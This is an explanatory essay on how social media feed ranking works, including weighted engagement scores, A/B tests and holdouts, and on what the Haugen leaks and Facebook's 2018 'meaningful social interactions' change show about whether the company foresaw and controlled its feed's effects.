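# What internal platform documents show about whether firms understood and steered their ranking systems

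## How a social media feed is ranked, and what it means to understand or steer it

A social media feed is the list of posts or videos that a person scrolls through on opening an app such as Facebook, Instagram, X or TikTok. Hardly anyone reaches the end, so the order of the posts decides much of what people read and watch. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites Instagram's figure that users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, before the company began ranking them. A ranking system is the software that scores the posts, videos or pages a platform could show a person and orders them. European Union law uses the term "recommender system", which also covers the ranking of search results. A large platform runs several ranking systems at once. Meßmer and Degeling's *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023)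 counts at least six places on YouTube where the company recommends something.

Since 2021, leaks, lawsuits, company audits and releases of source code have made public a lot of internal material on how Facebook, Twitter (now X), TikTok, Google and others rank content. People who have read it disagree about whether the owners get what they want from their ranking systems or have partly lost control of them. Judging the documents requires knowing what a ranking system consists of, which parts of it people set, and how a firm's staff find out what a change has done.

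### From a thousand posts to one screen

Meta's *How machine learning powers Facebook's News Feed ranking algorithm* describes the steps Facebook uses to rank the News Feed. Other large platforms appear to work on the same basic principles, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), which relies on public sources.

When someone opens Facebook, the software first gathers candidate posts. These include everything the person's friends, groups and followed pages have published since the last visit, along with some older posts that the person never scrolled down to or that friends have since started discussing. The average user has more than 1,000 candidates a day. Other platforms draw from a wider pool. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy report in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that half of the candidates for X's main feed come from accounts the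 user doesn't follow. Automatic filters remove posts that break the platform's rules.

Scoring a thousand posts thoroughly for each of two billion people would take too much computing, so a small, quick model first cuts each person's list to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely the person is to like, comment on, share or otherwise respond to each post. A formula combines those estimates into one score, and the software sorts the posts by score. A last pass adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of videos. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives much the same steps and the same figure of about 500.

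Some engineers now replace the whole sequence with one large generative model that outputs the list directly. Most such models still supply candidates to a separate ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Even OneRec, the first one-step system, works best with a separate ranker. In a live test, time spent in the app rose by 0.01% when OneRec's own top picks were shown and by 0.54% when a second model chose among its candidates.

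### The scoring formula

The estimates come from machine learning. Engineers fit a model to records of what users did when they saw earlier posts, and the fitted model then gives a probability for each action on a new post. In effect it answers the question of how people similar to this user reacted to posts similar to this one. LinkedIn's engineers, in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), describe starting with three weeks of feed records and then updating the model every day. The probabilities are mostly small. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, by Narayanan's account, and the models are far better at predicting crowds than individuals. (Engagement is whatever users do that a platform can count, such as likes, comments, shares and time spent.)

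To get from several probabilities to one score, the software multiplies each by a number and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × probability of action₁) + (weight₂ × probability of action₂) + …

The formula multiplies each predicted action by a number called a weight. Suppose a platform is ranking two posts for a user named Ruth: her cousin's photo of a new kitchen, and a local newspaper's article about a plan to charge for parking. The weights are 1 for a like, 8 for a comment and 5 for a share.

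| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Article: probability | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 8 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Share | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Score | | | 0.51 | | 0.68 |

The article ranks first, although Ruth is six times as likely to like the photo. Each score is the expected number of points from showing her that post, and at these weights a small chance of a comment adds more to the score than a good chance of a like. If the company cuts the weight on comments from 8 to 3, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.41 to the article's 0.38.

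Companies also demote posts, which means deliberately cutting a post's score to show it to fewer people without removing it. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts posts into categories) marks the parking article as probable clickbait, and the company halves the scores of such posts. The article's score drops to 0.34, and the photo moves up.

Real formulas often have hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which summarizes a day of discussion among people from universities and seven large platforms. But the core is still a weighted sum. Facebook's 2018 point system, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was a sum that gave far more points for a comment than for a like. Twitter's formula, the first that a major platform published, was also a weighted sum, as the Knight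 First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* explains. X's 2026 code keeps the sum and changes only the weights, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026).

Anyone can do this arithmetic, but a post's score alone isn't enough to predict how many people will see it. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and demoted it by different amounts. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. These numbers come from a toy model, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on any real platform. The simulation does show how an engineer can know exactly how much a post was demoted and still be badly wrong about the effect.

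### What people set and what the models learn

In 2010 people set nearly all of the ranking themselves. Facebook's formula at the time, EdgeRank, contained engineers' judgments of how much a photo should count relative to a text post, and a hand-written rule for how close a user was to the person posting. Machine learning has since replaced most of those judgments. People still choose the goals, the weights, which kinds of post to demote and by how much, the rules about variety, and whether to launch a change. The models learn the probabilities, along with whatever patterns in behaviour make those probabilities accurate.

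Most of the goals come from the platform's business. Edelson and colleagues note in the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that TikTok and YouTube typically sell advertisements by the view, while Facebook and X more often charge for a click or a purchase. TikTok and YouTube therefore have more reason to lengthen visits, and Facebook and X have more reason to get people to click. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) write in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that a large Chinese short-video platform's business goals determine the weights.

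The models can learn things that nobody asked them to learn. Some years ago, Black Netflix users complained that the company was choosing film thumbnails to match their race. Netflix answered that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan argues that both can be true, because a model can infer something close to race from viewing history without anyone intending it.

The distinction between what people set and what software learns is also blurred. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026) describes an automatic search that sets Instagram's weights, so engineers don't pick each one themselves. The search tries out weights on live users and keeps adjusting them to improve a few headline measures that people have chosen. Because it tunes all the weights together, adding one new term disturbs the setting of every other. Demotions also combine human choices with learned ones, since a person decides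 that clickbait should lose half its score and a classifier identifies which posts are clickbait.

The word "weight" can cause confusion because it also refers to the internal numbers of a neural network, which are normally set by training. In *Weight Coding* (2026), however, AI agents edit these numbers directly in a system that recommends Pins, the posts on Pinterest. In live tests on groups of about 10 million users, every set of edits aimed at engagement in general raised the rate at which people opened a Pin for a closer look, though saves sometimes fell.

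### How a firm decides that a change worked

A change to the product usually raises one number and lowers another, so a firm needs a rule for deciding which number counts. Its success metric is the number it uses to judge whether a change worked. The firm measures this afterwards over many people, for example by counting how many came back each day. The success metric is therefore different from the scoring formula, which runs every time someone opens the app and uses predictions about one person and one post.

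People who say a platform "maximises engagement" often conflate different levels at which a firm can pursue a metric. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four: the goal of the whole company, such as daily users or revenue; a team's target over six to twelve months; the measure used to decide whether to release a change; and the terms in the ranking formula. Goals at different levels can conflict. When YouTube moved in 2012 from maximising clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time, it reported that clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back in the long run.

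Companies usually decide whether to launch a change by running an A/B test, an experiment that gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. Suppose a team wants to cut the comment weight from 8 to 3, as in Ruth's case, and tests the new weight on 1% of users for two weeks. Because the users were chosen at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the new weight. Suppose comments fall by 3% and the number of days on which people open the app rises by 0.1%. A company that judges changes by comments would reject the new weight, while one that judges them by days of use would launch it. The decision therefore depends on the company's choice of metric as well as on the test results.

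Even with a metric fixed, nobody has a reliable way to find the weights that best serve it. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate which weights would keep the most users over the long run. Estimating this by experiment would take many large, long tests, so firms try only a small part of the range of possible weights. Observational data are more plentiful, but users who comment a lot differ from other users in ways that are hard to control for.

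### What the tests miss

A launch test typically runs for a week or two, but some effects take longer to appear and can even change sign. Cunningham and colleagues report two such cases. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising above that of the comparison group. Facebook gave one random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms in the ranking formula. After a month that group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more posts seen, but after two years it was less active. In both cases, a decision at the usual two weeks would probably have gone against the company's own interests.

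A firm can measure a feature's long-run effect with a holdout, a group of users who go without the feature for a long time. Firms keep some holdouts, but they make too many changes in half a year to hold out a separate group for each. They therefore have good long-run evidence on a few large decisions and very little on the rest.

An A/B test also assumes that what happens to one user does not affect another, but users of a social network do affect one another. If a new ranking makes Ruth share more, her friends in the comparison group receive more, and some share back. This narrows the gap between the groups, so the test understates the effect of the change. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, measured this problem at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. They tested the same package of changes, meant to increase sharing, in two ways at the same time.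 The first test assigned users individually and showed a 7.8% rise in sharing. The second divided some 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with one another, and assigned whole clusters. About 90% of the shares counted then stayed within a group, compared with half in the first test, and the measured rise was 26.6%. That figure is probably still a little low, since some sharing still crossed between groups.

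A test can also err in the other direction and overstate a change's benefit. When a platform tests a change on creators rather than viewers, the creators who get a boost take slots from those who do not, as *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) explains. The comparison counts that loss as part of the gain, much of which would disappear if every creator got the change. The two groups can also affect each other through shared training data, a problem that *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) analyses. If test users watch more recent videos, for example, the models for both groups train on records of that behaviour.

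A/B tests are least able to detect harms to a whole society. If a ranking change made politics nastier, it would do so for users in both the test and control groups, and for people who have never opened the app, so comparing the groups might show no difference. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) reports that firms have known about spillovers between users for decades and have built test designs to deal with them. This matters when a firm says it did not know about a harm because an A/B test found none.

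Publishers are the other people whom a small test leaves out. A newspaper will not rewrite its headlines because 1% of readers have a new feed. It may well do so once everyone has. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, both at the games platform Roblox, write the resulting error as a difference:

bias = (effect measured while a small share of users has the new version) − (effect if everyone had it)

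One paper describes a redesign of the thumbnail images in a recommendation feed. Two phases of testing before launch found no significant effect. After launch the key measures rose, and the paper suggests that creators had by then made better images for the new format, while the system was learning from the extra attention those images got. The paper gives no figures, so the case illustrates the problem but not its size. Tests before launch would also miss harmful effects that arise in the same way. Once the newspaper behind the parking article learns that comments carry eight points, it has a reason to end every story with a question that starts a quarrel, and a two-week test on a few users would contain none of those stories.

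### Four questions about control

"Understanding" and "steering" a ranking system cover four abilities: foreseeing an effect, explaining it, correcting it, and directing the system to a result the firm chooses. The internal documents are easier to judge when these abilities are considered separately.

To foresee is to say roughly what a change will do before making it, as when the traffic office names the streets that will clog before it closes a bridge. To explain is to trace an effect to its cause afterward, as when the office works out that deliveries to the market cause the Thursday jam. To correct is to remove an unwanted effect while keeping what one wants to keep, as when the office retimes some lights and clears the jam without moving it two streets away. To direct is to produce a chosen result on demand, as when the office turns every light green for an ambulance.

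A traffic office can be good at one of these and bad at another. It can get an ambulance across town quickly without knowing why traffic is bad on Thursdays. It can also clear the Thursday jam by adjusting the lights until traffic moves, without ever learning the cause. Similarly, a firm can push a chosen post to the top of millions of feeds and be unable to explain why another post got there without help.

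Luo and colleagues report that a platform passed one of these tests and failed another with a single change. In the spring of 2022, the Chinese short-video platform tried to encourage people to go to bed. It had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late, and for a week it added a small bonus to those videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The bonus changed the feed as intended. In the researchers' sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of those in the test group got a reminder, against 2.3% of the others. But late-night use in the test group rose by 14.75% over the week and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

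The random assignment makes the rise hard to dispute, but the explanation for it is less certain. Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and that the reminders produced evidence of this, which the model's next update incorporated. Consistent with this explanation, feeds later shifted towards games, anime and sport, which people who watch celebrity videos also tend to watch. The researchers inferred the explanation from viewing patterns, without inspecting the model, and had to argue against the rival explanation that the reminders simply worked as advertisements for celebrity content.

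The case also shows that whether a firm can steer its ranking system depends heavily on what counts as the result it chose. It is fairly easy to get a particular video into the feed, but harder to get people to sleep, because that also depends on what users do and on the next round of training.

Two readings of the internal documents lead to different answers to the four questions. On the owner-control reading, ranking systems do what their owners want, and the owners have accepted the harms for the sake of profit.

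On the loss-of-control reading, owners set goals for their ranking systems but cannot reliably foresee, explain or correct what the systems do. If so, some of the harms were ones that nobody chose and that staff did not know how to undo.

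## Where the internal documents come from and how far they can be trusted

Much of the evidence for both readings reached the public through Frances Haugen, who joined Facebook as a product manager in 2019 and used her phone to photograph thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in May 2021. Downloads or screenshots would have been more likely to arouse suspicion, according to her legal team's account in Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*. Duke Today's *Facebook Whistleblower to Students* (2023) puts the total at 22,000 pages. Many of the documents are staff conversations on Workplace, an internal discussion board that looks much like Facebook, according to New America's *Meta's Missteps*.

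### How the files became public

Haugen went first to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, whose series *The Facebook Files* began on 13 September 2021. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* (2021) noted that week that the Journal had not said how it got the memos. Haugen also disclosed the files to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator that polices what companies tell investors, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. She identified herself on television on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

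On 7 October she offered the redacted files to a group that grew to include 17 other American news organisations. Deccan Herald's *Inside the big Facebook leak*, a reprinted New York Times column, describes the video call, which the Journal's editors left early. These outlets and a parallel group in Europe agreed to publish from 25 October, and most of them called the files the Facebook Papers.

Despite all this coverage, readers saw few of the documents themselves. In a public conversation transcribed by Hendrix (2022) in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, Horwitz recalls that Haugen had allowed the Journal to publish them in full but that the paper did not want to. The technology site Gizmodo, which had access through the Senate's copies, published some of them and recruited six outside experts, most of them academics, to help review the files.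 Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, list what Gizmodo released and when: 28 files on the 2020 election and the attack on the US Capitol in April 2022, 37 on ranking in May, and further batches until June 2023. Their log entries total 180 documents, about one in seven of the more than 1,300 they count in the cache.

Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab opened a searchable archive, FBarchive, in October 2023. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, it holds about 20,000 images and more than 800 documents, which someone sent to the lab anonymously in November 2021. The archive has fewer documents than Gizmodo counts but nearly as many pages as Haugen took, so Gizmodo and the lab may have divided the same pages differently.

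Before Haugen, Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data analyst, gave the Guardian a separate set of files, the basis of a series in April 2021. Soni (2021), in *A tale of two Facebook leaks*, says they concern disinformation and harassment in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras, where leaders artificially inflated their own popularity. The files have less to do with how Facebook ranked posts.

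Internal documents become public through leaks, company releases and lawsuits, and a different party selects them in each case. A leaker picks what to copy. A company picks what to publish about itself, as Twitter did with its code. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand whole categories of files, including ones the company would rather keep private, but the other side's lawyers then pick the exhibits that help them win. Some files pass through two of these routes. The software firm Six4Three gathered Facebook documents for a lawsuit, a British parliamentary committee released them, and Facebook complained of selective leaking, as TechCentral reported. Court exhibits can also be more recent than Haugen's files. In 2026 a California jury heard about a staff chat from 2023, two years after she left Facebook.

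### Who chose the files, and from which teams

Haugen worked on civic misinformation and then on counter-espionage, according to her testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Civic misinformation was the work of an integrity team, Facebook's name for staff whose job was to reduce misinformation, abuse and other harmful content. She and Horwitz first met in December 2020, around the time that Facebook dissolved the Civic Integrity group. (The company's position is that it merged the group into a larger team.)

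In the spring of 2021 Haugen learned that Facebook's rules did not let her work from Puerto Rico, where she had moved, and that she had about three weeks left at the company. Horwitz flew out to see her. In the conversation that Hendrix transcribed, Horwitz says he never asked her to take particular files but was "pushing" her. By then she was searching well outside her own job, including in presentations from Instagram's leaders. She says she learned from his questions what the public most wanted to know.

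The collection therefore leans towards integrity work and newsworthy topics, as the titles in Gizmodo's list show. Fourteen files in the ranking batch concern demotions. Other batches cover hate speech, Covid-19, teenagers and polarisation. The three files under advertising concern the news site Breitbart, bans and political fundraising. If Facebook's growth or sales staff wrote about how much revenue a ranking change would bring in, little of that writing appears among the published titles.

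Integrity staff spent their days on the worst cases and had to argue for fixes that other teams resisted. Their memos therefore tend to record refused fixes, which support the owner-control reading, and unwelcome surprises, which support the loss-of-control reading. Routine successes, such as an engineer correctly predicting that a new weight would raise comments by 1%, are harder to find because they gave staff little reason to write anything a whistleblower would copy. Researchers therefore cannot use the files to work out how often Facebook's engineers predicted an effect correctly.

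Haugen could reach files from other teams because Workplace was so open, and some of the published notes come from people who worked on the News Feed itself. So although the collection leans toward some teams' work, it covers more than one team.

### What the public still can't see

Gizmodo removed personal details of junior employees and of users in Facebook's studies. It also held back methods for fighting trafficking, disinformation and voter manipulation that criminals might learn to evade. *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public. Here's Why and How* (2021) explains that Gizmodo expected to start with the files that needed the fewest redactions, so the public part of the cache probably has the least information about how Facebook detected bad posts and cut their reach.

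One gap in the published documents concerns ranking directly. A Facebook employee or team wrote a series of notes, in at least five parts, on meaningful social interactions, the 2018 point system. Gizmodo published parts two, four and five but left out one and three, saying they contained sensitive information about Meta. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe the series as explaining everything about the measure, so anyone relying on Gizmodo's copies has to reconstruct parts of that explanation from other notes.

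FBarchive's redactions also make it harder to tell whether two memos expressing concern came from the same person. The Harvard team left in the names of top executives but removed those of people outside top management, such as engineers. This protects people who never expected the public to read what they wrote.

Some information may have been suppressed before anyone could leak it. A former Meta researcher told the Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company had suppressed and interfered with internal research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*). In the 2023 chat from the California case, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had redacted safety information before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). These are accusations from one side of each case. If they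 are true, an absence of memos raising concerns in later years would not show that staff had stopped worrying.

### The interests of the people involved

Haugen made her disclosures to the regulator to show that things inside Facebook were worse than its executives had told investors. This gave her a reason to choose documents in which the company's private view contradicted its public one. She also wanted Congress to act, and a communications firm founded by a former aide to Barack Obama helped manage the release to the press.

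The Journal's owner, News Corp, also had interests at stake. It competed with Facebook for advertising, and it owns the New York Post. In October 2020 Facebook announced that it was reducing the reach of a Post story about Joe Biden's son, and Senator John Thune later pointed out the common ownership in a written question to Haugen. But the Journal's opinion pages accused Haugen of wanting to censor political speech, so News Corp's publications did not take a single position. Reporters at rival organisations later read the same files. Their work is a check on how the Journal quoted the documents, though it can't correct for any material Haugen didn't take.

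According to the Journal's series, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, warned Facebook that its 2018 ranking change rewarded divisive posts. BuzzFeed depended heavily on Facebook for readers, so Peretti had a commercial reason to want the formula changed. He also had unusually good figures on which articles spread. His warning is evidence that Facebook heard the complaint. It is also a reason to look for measurements of the change's effects by someone with less at stake.

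### One employee's memo and the company's decision

In written answers to senators, Haugen described how Facebook changed its ranking. Someone, often a product manager, proposed an idea, and engineers tested it. They sent the results to other teams, including Growth and Policy, and the change went live only if those teams agreed. Staff then watched the main metrics and might switch the change off.

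A leaked memo can come from any point on that path. Gizmodo's ranking batch includes an open discussion of whether a sticker posted as a comment should count for less, and a half-yearly plan marked as work in progress. The word "launch" in a title isn't a reliable guide either. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe one note with that word in its title, about political posts, as announcing an experiment.

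The best-known file in the batch is a slide deck from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?". One employee wrote it, answered "Probably", and argued that ranking had made Facebook friendships shallower. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Cameron and colleagues conclude from this and other files that employees see ranking as too complex ever to get right. A handful of notes can only show that some employees thought so. The view would strongly support the loss-of-control reading if Facebook's engineers in general held it.

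An employee's seniority makes their messages only slightly better evidence of the company's view. MLex (2026) reported that jurors in Tennessee saw messages in which a senior Meta researcher called allegations by more than 40 state attorneys general "somewhat hard to refute". The researcher was well placed to judge, but the company had not adopted that judgement.

Facebook's spokeswoman said that Haugen had worked there for less than two years and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives, according to The Nation Thailand's *The education of Frances Haugen* (2021), a reprinted Washington Post profile. Platformer's *The Facebook whistleblower testifies* reports that current employees said finding documents on a server did not qualify her to describe the research in them. These objections are a fair reason to discount her account of why executives decided as they did, but a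 weaker reason to doubt the documents, which other people wrote.

### Meta's claim that outsiders misread the research

Meta objects to how people read the files but has not argued that they are fakes. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations. He wrote that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweigh their benefits and that no single study is conclusive. John Pinette, a communications executive, called the leak "a curated selection out of millions of documents" in tweets that Gruber (2021) reproduced. In August 2026 a high-ranking Meta data analyst told the Tennessee jury that the company should not release its user research because the leak had taught him that people would misinterpret and misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz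 Tells Jury*.

News reports widely repeated that 30% of teenage girls felt Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies. Michigan Public (2021) reported that this figure was based on 150 respondents, according to Facebook's notes on the slides. Even a proper random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and Facebook had not designed the research to be nationally representative. The Journal's similar figure of 32% concerned only girls at times when they already felt bad about their bodies. Facebook also noted on one deck that the method could not test whether Instagram caused harm.

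Those notes come from two decks that the company released with annotations on 29 September 2021. Raychoudhury (2021) says in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that staff made the slides for colleagues who understood the limits of the research. This is plausible, and slides can be hard to interpret without the talk that went with them.

The objection is much weaker against a memo that reports an A/B test of a ranking change, because such a test can support a claim about cause. The charge that the files were curated is serious against anyone who uses them to say how common a worry was at Facebook. It hardly affects the claim that someone raised the worry, because no number of favorable unpublished documents would change that. Those documents might include a colleague's refutation, but Meta has them and could publish them.

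The analyst's remedy would leave outsiders with even less context. Platformer instead recommended in 2021 that platforms regularly publish research of public interest, explain it, and give researchers the data behind it. Meta does some of this. MLex (2026) reported that Bryce Bartlett, Meta's vice president for analytics and research, told the Tennessee jury that a study using the company's data was under way at Oxford.

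### What would settle a disputed memo

Suppose an integrity team reports in a memo that cutting the weight on comments from 8 to 3 reduced abusive replies by 5%. To check this, an outsider would need the size of each test group, the dates, the results on every measure the team tracked, and the code that produced the figures. Haugen pressed senators to require the code, because every analysis involves assumptions and a company can choose the ones that suit it. Shared data also need checking. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that it had accidentally left about half of its US users out of a dataset it had given to social scientists, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

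Experiment data would show whether the effect was real, but showing what the company believed would require documents from several teams. If the growth team had written a note reporting the same drop in abuse, and whoever rejected the change had acknowledged both documents, it would no longer matter much that the first memo came from someone whose job was to find abuse. Court cases are the most likely source of such sets of documents, since lawyers can ask for the replies as well as the memo.

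A single authentic, dated memo proves that someone inside the firm knew or believed something by that date. If the memo came before a ranking change and predicted its effect, at least one employee foresaw it. The memo can't prove that the effect was real, because its author may have misread a test or guessed. It also can't prove that the firm as a whole understood the effect. Haugen told the senators that staff working on growth often undid safety changes, because teams did not talk to each other and the algorithms were hard to understand. If she was right, one team at Facebook could have known what a change had done while another, in good faith, reversed the fix for it.

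## Facebook's 2018 ranking change: what staff foresaw, measured and proposed

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than they had before. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the third article in the Journal's series, that "original broadcast" posts had been declining for years and that nothing the company tried had stopped it. An example of such a post is a paragraph someone writes about the death of their dog. The company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. In a 2020 memo, a data scientist wrote that the teams who studied the drop "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that video and other professional content was part of the problem, and Facebook rebuilt its ranking around that guess.

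Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018 as a way to improve users' well-being. He said research suggested that passively watching video was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Training videos and internal memos gave the decline in engagement as another reason. In one video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. On that view, the two motives would conflict only when a change helped users but reduced engagement. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, says Facebook executives told Republicans in June 2018 that the change was also meant to counter what the company considered misinformation.

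### A point system built in a month

Facebook's News Feed staff adopted "meaningful interactions" as their goal in November 2017. They had a set of weights by 21 December, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the leaked files. In the internal note explaining the weights, staff asked how "rigorous research and science" could settle them in little more than a month.

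Staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about who responded than about the form of the response. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Staff also used results from experiments, which gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, to predict how many original posts people would go on to write. A comment's weight therefore partly reflected how well comments got their recipients to post again. Haugen described the same logic more critically in her Senate testimony (Rev, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*), saying that Facebook picks posts so that you will give "little hits of dopamine to your friends", who then produce more.

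For the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare with no added text 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. To count as significant, it needed at least five different tokens (roughly, words) or, for reshares and messages, a photo or video. Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report either 5 or 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number for how close the two users were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

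Suppose Ruth's cousin posts a photo of a new kitchen and the local newspaper posts an article about parking charges. The photo gets responses only from friends, which count in full, while everyone who responds to the article is a stranger.

| Interaction | Points each | Photo: number | Photo: points | Article: number | Article: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 60 |
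| Plain reshare | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 2 | 60 | 30 | 900 |
| Total | | | 130 | | 995 |
| Total after closeness | | | 130 | | 298.5 |

The article loses 70% of its points because the people arguing under it are strangers, but it still scores more than twice as much as the photo. The content of the comments does not affect the score, so five words of abuse earn the same 30 points as five words of congratulation. Haugen told the senators that the measure "didn't care if you bullied someone". Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society made a related criticism to Metz, saying that the note does not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

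Hagey and Horwitz describe these points as a system for measuring the change's success, so they were not the ranking formula itself. The company arranged the News Feed to produce as much "meaningful" interaction as possible, so the formula must have resembled the measure, but neither article shows that the two used identical numbers. With MSI as the metric, if an engineer found a way to reduce quarrels, MSI would fall, and colleagues would record the fall as a drawback.

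A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that the company ran three tests on a subset of users before launch, with the scale at different strengths, and that the change was no "sea change", since likes, comments and shares had counted before. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, thought a change of this kind needed thousands of different tests because it amounted to rewiring the whole network. The type of test may matter more than the number. For the reasons Zheng and Zhao give, even a thousand tests on small groups of users would not have shown how publishers behave once everyone has the new feed.

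### What the company predicted correctly

Tests in August 2018 matched most of Facebook's expectations. Time on the platform fell, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy than content from distant acquaintances, and users found it more meaningful.

The company had also warned that publishers would probably suffer. According to figures from the data firm Comscore that Hagey and Horwitz cite, traffic in the first half of 2018 was 13% lower than in the previous six months at BuzzFeed, 12% lower at ABC News and 46% lower at Breitbart. These declines are in the direction Facebook predicted, but the before-and-after comparisons also include the effects of everything else that happened to those sites.

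In a November 2019 look-back, staff called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" in 2018, including revenue and daily users. They also listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the gains, which seems to conflict with the August tests. The documents may use different measures, since a person can spend longer on the feed and less time on Facebook's other pages and videos. Zuckerberg's public claim that the company was giving up engagement for its users' good describes the results poorly, because the change reduced time spent somewhat but was, by the company's own account, good for business.

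In April 2018, about three months after launch, staff found that reliance on MSI was unexpectedly "hurting" the number of people in India who used Facebook daily on Android phones. They concluded that showing more recommended video would make up for the loss, and by the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" of MSI plus video. When the unexpected effect was a loss of users, then, Facebook adjusted the ranking country by country within about five months of finding it.

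### The complaints about outrage

In May 2018 an employee wrote in a slide deck titled "Is Ranking Good?" that ranking by engagement risks favouring problematic content "insofar as" such content is more engaging, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*. The employee nonetheless supported ranking. In the passages that Cameron and colleagues quote, the employee calls the evidence in its favour "extensive, and nearly universal" and says that use of Facebook drops at once wherever staff turn ranking off.

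The deck's case against ranking is that it makes people less selective about whom they accept as friends. When a feed shows every post in order, people have a reason to turn down a dull acquaintance, whose posts would fill the screen. Good ranking hides those posts, so people accept almost anyone. Bad content then has more routes along which to spread, and personal posts feel less private. This is a plausible explanation of why "original broadcast" posts had been declining, and it would mean that ranking itself, not only video, contributed to the decline. However, the quoted passages contain no measurement of this effect.

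That summer Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. People often dislike a redesign, so a comparison with a holdout, a group of users kept on the old ranking, would be a better guide. Facebook had a holdout, and two of the files that Gizmodo released concern surveys about it. Cameron and colleagues write that these files cover users' overall response, but they don't give the result.

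In his complaint in the autumn, Jonah Peretti cited a BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. On the 2018 scale, the comments alone would have earned 144,000 points if each contained five different words and came from a stranger. BuzzFeed's other material, such as news videos and articles about animals, had trouble reaching people. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

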